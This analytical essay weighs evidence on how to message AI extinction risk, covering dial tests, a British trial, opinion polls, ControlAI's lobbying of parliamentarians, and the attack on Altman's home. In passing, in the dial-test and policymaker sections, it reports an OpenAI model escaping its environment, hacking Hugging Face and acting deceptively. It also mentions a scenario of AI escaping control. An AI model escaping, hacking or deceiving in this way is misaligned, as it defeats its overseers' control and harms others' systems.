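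*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, describes tests of whole scripts instead of single messages. In July and August 2026, separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women registered their reactions to them on a dial. The script began with current problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to emerging problems, and only then to catastrophe and to AI itself threatening people. It ended with proposals for regulation.

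In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the warnings with this story. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed future dangers as implausible.

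This is encouraging for those who want to start with familiar harms and build up to catastrophe, but Engagious chose that order in advance and reports no script that opened with extinction. It also made other changes between rounds, such as openly acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction. The summary doesn't include the number of participants or the sponsor.

Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", but none would halt AI development. A campaigner who wants only these measures may not need to mention extinction. Some conservative men feared American rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

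### From concern to action

The founder relied on a randomised, pre-registered trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. The trial tested eleven AI harms by measuring how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about them. The founder's post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

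The post does not explain how the lab calculated the index. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants, the lab said it planned to measure both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The index probably combines measures like these. Because the top score is exactly 100, the lab seems to have set the strongest harm at 100 and scaled the others against it. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers would act, or that extinction is one-seventh as motivating as environmental harm. The ranking is informative, but the gap between 14 and 100 could reflect a large difference in behaviour or a fairly small one.

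More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than stating an intention, but the founder gives only one figure for the whole sample, which doesn't show that people who read about extinction signed less often. The groups may also have been too small to reveal modest differences. If the lab divided its participants evenly among the eleven harms, about 315 people read about each, and a gap of less than about seven percentage points between two signing rates could easily be due to chance.

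The lab's founder, James Özden, had worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and the lab's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund. Random assignment prevents researchers from steering the keenest participants to a favourite cause, but it can't guarantee that the researchers write equally well about every harm.

Job loss did well in the American test and badly in the British one, though the British do worry about it. *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reports on a King's College London survey of more than 4,500 people, in which seven in ten worried about the economic effects of job losses from AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found a likely explanation in their focus groups. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who feels that way can find a message about jobs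 the most compelling of four and still respond by retraining rather than writing to an MP.

The two studies also differed in country and method, and the American one had no environmental theme to compete with jobs. In the British trial, anger was the only emotion, anxiety included, that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms happening now and out of concern for others. But the lab did not assign people to be angry, and people who anger easily over politics may be more likely to sign petitions anyway.

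Reading about AI-enabled warfare raised people's concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Perhaps weapons help readers imagine how everyone might die, which the bare claim does not. In this case, concern did spread from one harm to another, as the founder hopes it will. But war already involves mass death, so it is much more closely related to extinction than a child's AI companion is.

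The founder thinks behaviour outside the trial supports its findings. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is uneven because marching takes more effort than signing, and the residents had a particular building to oppose. The founder acknowledges that they were also worried about their water supply and electricity bills, and they may not have cared what the computers were for.

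Search data give a little more support. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots. The news about suicides seems to have led some people to look for a remedy, though people who had heard the extinction warnings could have searched for other phrases.

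### Public opinion over time

Americans have grown more worried about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found that half were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Half also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, while 5 per cent expected it to make them better. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in March, seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. People in other countries are more hopeful. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, reports that majorities in most of them think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, though nervousness is growing.

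Fear of losing control of AI is also common, but how common depends heavily on the question and on which answers are counted. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,509 Americans in the summer of 2025. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69 per cent were concerned about that prospect. Its *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, based on the same survey, gives a figure of 85 per cent. The figures fall to 41 and 58 per cent when only people who were very or extremely concerned are counted.

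Other polls fall within that range. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults in August 2025, reported by Futurism, found that 67 per cent believed AI would have consequences beyond our control. The first wave of Americans on AI, a tracking survey that began in 2026, found that 77 per cent thought AI was already behaving in ways its developers did not intend, or was likely to. Neither question mentions extinction, and someone who has only seen a chatbot give a wrong answer could agree with both.

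These differences help explain conflicting claims about whether extinction warnings have failed. The founder writes that Seismic found concern about loss of control had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, despite more talk of existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern has held steady at around 60 per cent, and they also cite Seismic's survey.

Their account is more credible. Seismic did the fieldwork in June 2025, so a two-year trend would need an earlier figure, probably from someone else's poll with different wording. A fall of this size could come from comparing the share of people who were at all concerned in one poll with the share who were very concerned in another, but it is not clear that this happened. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, mentions no such fall and describes concern about AI as close to breaking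 into the mainstream. Trippenbach and Scala also had good reason to report a collapse if their organisation had found one, since it would have strengthened their case against extinction warnings. The halving should not count as evidence until somebody produces the two questions behind the figures.

Salience is harder to track than concern. When Seismic asked about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries to name important problems, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, in June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey by the polling firm Public First in which AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries as a worry. Public First covered more countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, and compared AI with a different set of problems, so the two results do not establish that salience rose.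 If it did rise, it would be hard to tell which kind of message caused it, because Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the news about teenage suicides and hundreds of local campaigns against data centres all came in the same twelve months.

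## Policymakers and the political backlash

### Soares's evidence and the Californian bill

Soares says officials respond well to blunt warnings. His main evidence is the dinner at which an elected official was more worried than the advocates, and the strong praise for the book from five of seven national security professionals. He is open about how he got this evidence, writing in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that he and his colleagues also emailed famous strangers, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and got few replies. They did far better with people they could reach through a friend of a friend, including Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Soares couldn't recall any of those approaches failing, but the table they tried to record them in had "devolved into chaos".

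Asking for endorsements mostly reveals who likes a book, since people who dislike it can ignore the request. The seven security professionals are better evidence because Soares says how many he approached, though not how he chose them. Those he quotes on the book's website had all left government, so they could praise the book without having to defend a policy afterwards, unlike the members of Congress who kept their praise private.

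Soares and a friend also disagree about SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares says that early drafts had "the faintest of teeth", that the legislature removed them, and that the version it passed more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who helped write the bill, thinks it was slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker.

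Soares thinks the bill was too timid for politicians to recognise that it was about extinction. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both treated AI as an ordinary young industry. Soares finds this natural, because someone who expected everybody to die would be unlikely to respond by asking for an annual report.

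The veto fits both accounts, as Soares acknowledges. Choosing between them would require knowing what the governor would have done with a milder bill and with a bolder one, and he saw neither. The remarks by Cruz and Vance don't help much, since both were national politicians with no vote in California. The friend was later impressed by the book's endorsements, but still wasn't sure that SB 1047 should have been bolder. Blunt warnings might not have worked in 2023, even if they worked in 2025.

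### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has taken its message to many more officials. It began in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff write to parliamentarians, explain the danger at a meeting and ask them to support a public statement. Later they ask supporters to give speeches, question ministers or propose amendments. Leticia García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 of them with parliamentarians rather than only their staff.

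When ControlAI first showed its statement to some staffers and MPs, they told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, more than 125 British lawmakers and more than 30 in Canada now support the campaign.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which they backed, attributes to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads the view that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", the wording of the one-sentence statement of 2023. It says that specialised AI helps growth, science and public services, but warns that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". It calls on Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

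The statement stops short of a plain extinction warning, because its signers endorse a report of what eminent people have said without adding that extinction is likely. They also ask for regulation rather than a ban. ControlAI's staff go further in meetings, arguing that nobody can develop superintelligence safely and that governments should prohibit it. But García Martínez also tells briefers to be open about how certain they are, and thinks parliamentarians distrust people who merely sound sure. The campaign proved the staffers wrong about the word "extinction", but it did not test whether 125 lawmakers would sign a statement that everyone will probably die.

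lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they declare, and ControlAI commented on their draft. By their figures, about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. It gathered 125 names in sixteen months, or about 94 a year, while the climate campaign Zero Hour gathered about 45 a year. Zero Hour was asking for support for a particular bill, though, which is arguably a harder thing to put one's name to.

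Of those 125 supporters, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, so they included roughly 46 of the 650 MPs. Few of them have much power over government policy. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one between ministers and ControlAI.

Still, some supporters have gone beyond signing and proposed legislation. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others proposed an amendment that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. In September, Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. Sobel argued for his bill mainly on national security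 grounds, calling superintelligence a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and urging colleagues to "take back control". MPs who come to the subject through a briefing on extinction may still prefer a different argument in Parliament.

In April 2026, a man who briefs ministerial advisers and senior civil servants in Europe suggested on LessWrong that the argument over wording is secondary. He estimated that about 2 per cent of the policymakers he deals with know enough to have an opinion, another 10 per cent have heard something, mostly from people who dismiss the danger, and about 88 per cent have never discussed the subject. Only one had mentioned Yudkowsky and Soares's book to him. He argued that the field lacks people to do the briefing.

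Gabriel Alfour, who devised the plan that ControlAI follows, makes a similar complaint in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). Alfour thinks other policy groups worry about respectability and the Overton window when most officials have never heard of the problem.

The percentages are one man's impression of his own contacts, but the shortage of briefers looks real, since García Martínez also met parliamentarians who were surprised by basic facts, such as that no engineer programs an AI to deceive its users. Wording still matters, because whoever reaches the 88 per cent has to choose what to say first, and officials who first heard a dismissal have often kept to it. ControlAI's success is better evidence for asking politicians directly than for talking to them about extinction, because nobody has briefed a comparable group of parliamentarians on jobs or deepfakes and then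 asked them for an equally public commitment.

### "Doomers" and the attack on Altman's home

As the warnings spread, some of the industry's allies began to treat the people giving them as political opponents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of the technology. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors also use the word "doomers". They accuse AI safety advocates of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included major donors to AI safety. The article describes a real effort to spread the message, including paid partnerships with YouTube creators, but paying for publicity doesn't make the worry insincere, and the industry's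 own funds are far larger.

The accusation became more serious on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and addresses of other AI executives. A Substack account in his name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he had joined PauseAI's public forum about two years earlier. PauseAI told Fortune (2026) that he had no role in the group. It said he had posted about 34 messages on the forum and that none explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous.

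Altman first suspected the influence of an "incendiary article", an investigation into his honesty published a few days before the attack. Mother Jones (2026) reports that he wrote about it hours after the attack, in a post where he also called fear about AI justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, then linked the attack to the dark view of humanity he attributed to "the Doomers", and said such ideas "do have consequences". NonZero Newsletter quotes both remarks, and also cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarmism, who thought talk of existential risk had shaped a long process of radicalisation.

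PauseAI replied that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Yudkowsky had also condemned private violence since 2023, when he distinguished it from states using force to uphold a treaty. One person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but added that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme acts. They wanted constant work to prevent this.

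If the accused man wrote the posts, he was probably thinking partly about extinction warnings, but the posts don't establish that the warnings caused the attack. When he appeared in court in July, details of his mental health emerged and a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). A week before the attack on Altman, someone carried out an armed attack on the home of an Indianapolis politician who supported a local data centre. If the data centre was the motive, messages about nearby, familiar harms can also precede violence.

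Attacking one executive makes little sense even on Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, since they hold that it doesn't matter which company builds superintelligence. But a frightened reader may not reason that far. Transformer notes that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have not produced comparable violence against oil executives, perhaps because organised politics gives angry people another way to act. This comparison is reassuring, but few climate campaigners have told the public that everyone alive will soon die.

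### Whether a mass movement would backfire

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warns against organised politics in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay published two weeks before the book came out. He thinks the public already broadly favours regulating AI, and that politicians trust this support because nobody appears to have manufactured it. When 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, he argues, they believed the opposition to the ban was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building a movement, he says, supporters of the ban could have dismissed that opposition as bought.

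He also doubts that a movement could stay useful. The policies that would make AI safer change as the technology does. A campaign built in 2023 around pausing at GPT-4's level would have been unworkable by 2025. Movements find it hard to drop a demand, especially when they have no visible measure of progress. Road safety campaigners can track deaths, which lets them move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. He expects people who join out of anger at technology companies to take the movement over.

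Much of this applies more strongly to messages about concrete harms than to plain extinction messages, because a campaign that recruits people over jobs or data centres is easier for those causes to capture. Leicht nevertheless recommends groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. He reasons that separate groups can each represent a real constituency without claiming to be a movement for AI safety.

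Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organised constituencies will shape what it passes. If so, staying out of mass politics would let others shape the law. Leicht's account of the Senate vote partly supports McCoy, since the opposition that impressed senators had well-known leaders, including Steve Bannon.

Leicht also fears guilt by association, and the case of John Sherman shows how it can arise. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman, its new director of public engagement, just over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

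Researchers who study protest use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence of a movement's most extreme members on support for its moderates. The effect is positive if the extreme members make the moderates look more reasonable, and negative if they make the public see the whole movement as extremist. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the effect on 2,772 people in two experiments, one on animal rights and one on climate.

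In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group called Climate Action Today, which wanted either to end all use of fossil fuels within a year or to phase out certain uses over fifteen years, depending on the version they saw. Separately, the researchers varied whether the group's members marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

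Violent tactics by the first group raised average support for the second group from 69.3 to 73.2, and willingness to act on its behalf from 48.9 to 53.1. An extreme agenda did not significantly change either measure. Both violence and an extreme agenda made people like the first group less.

Results from other experiments conflict on whether moderates benefit. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a study of 8,001 French people in which extreme protests did not help moderates and lowered support for climate policies. In two smaller studies reported by Anthropocene Magazine (2025), with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, such protests harmed the activists' image but not the wider cause.

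In 2023, people feared that Yudkowsky would discredit everyone who worried about AI. His demands are extreme, but his methods are articles, books and talks, and in the climate experiment extreme demands alone neither helped nor hurt the moderates. However, many readers of the TIME article thought he was advocating violence, and they may have reacted as they would to violent tactics. Simpson and colleagues also caution that radicals' effect on moderates could turn negative if opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. Calling all of them "doomers" may help opponents do this.

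Later events do not support the strong form of the fear. Later in 2023, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in evidence to a Senate forum that human extinction was the most likely outcome of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. A LessWrong commenter who had shared the fear later wrote that it had become less of a problem, because so many people now voiced concern that each could disown the others. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders visited Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices. If MacAskill is right that the article put off a potential donor, it did some harm, but the harm seems to have been to particular relationships rather than to the whole field.

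Moderates have also found it easy to keep their distance. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited them with taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### Why officials became more worried

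Official concern has fluctuated since the first warnings. Brookings noted that policymakers at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 had moved away from existential risks, and it welcomed the shift. A few months later, members of a House committee on China were discussing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said of American and Chinese AI alike that "it should not be released until we know it's safe". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described such awareness as unthinkable months before. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had not yet come out, so it cannot explain the change.

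Members of Congress also worried about risks other than extinction. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes a House discussion in April 2026 in which one member raised chatbots' handling of government data, another raised fake pornography, and a third raised the possibility that an AI might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill.

Advances in AI could explain much of this concern even without campaigning. García Martínez herself writes that deepfakes and the visible pace of development have made parliamentarians more willing to listen. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads ControlAI's campaign there. Speaking to Kamal Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, she cited the escape of OpenAI's model and its attack on Hugging Face, disclosed in July 2026, as a reason for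 urgent action. She also wants heavy investment in British AI to reduce the country's dependence on American and Chinese models. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links the British and American bills to growing fears of AI escaping human control.

The July incident can't explain why a hundred or more parliamentarians had already signed ControlAI's statement by February. Most of their colleagues saw the same advances and didn't sign, so the briefings probably mattered. Warnings and events may also work together, since an official who has heard a warning is more likely to see an escaped agent as a sign of something larger. But the advances came everywhere at once, so no country or parliament heard the warnings without also seeing the advances. Any campaign active in these years could claim some credit for the growing concern, whatever its message.

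The Sanders–Casar bill would ban AI that exceeds human abilities across many fields or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new Cabinet-level department had written safety rules, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Sanders compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a global pandemic, which is well short of human extinction. Pinsent Masons thought the proposal unlikely to advance in a Congress controlled by the president's party.

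Officials who take superintelligence seriously may conclude that they should build it first. In 2025, after reading *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes control within a few years, Vance said he didn't know whether the government could pause AI development. He feared that China would carry on and that Americans would end up "enslaved" to its AI. Soares was encouraged that Vance was at least facing the real problem. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the winner would die along with everyone else, and nothing Roll Call quotes from the speech suggests that Trump agrees.
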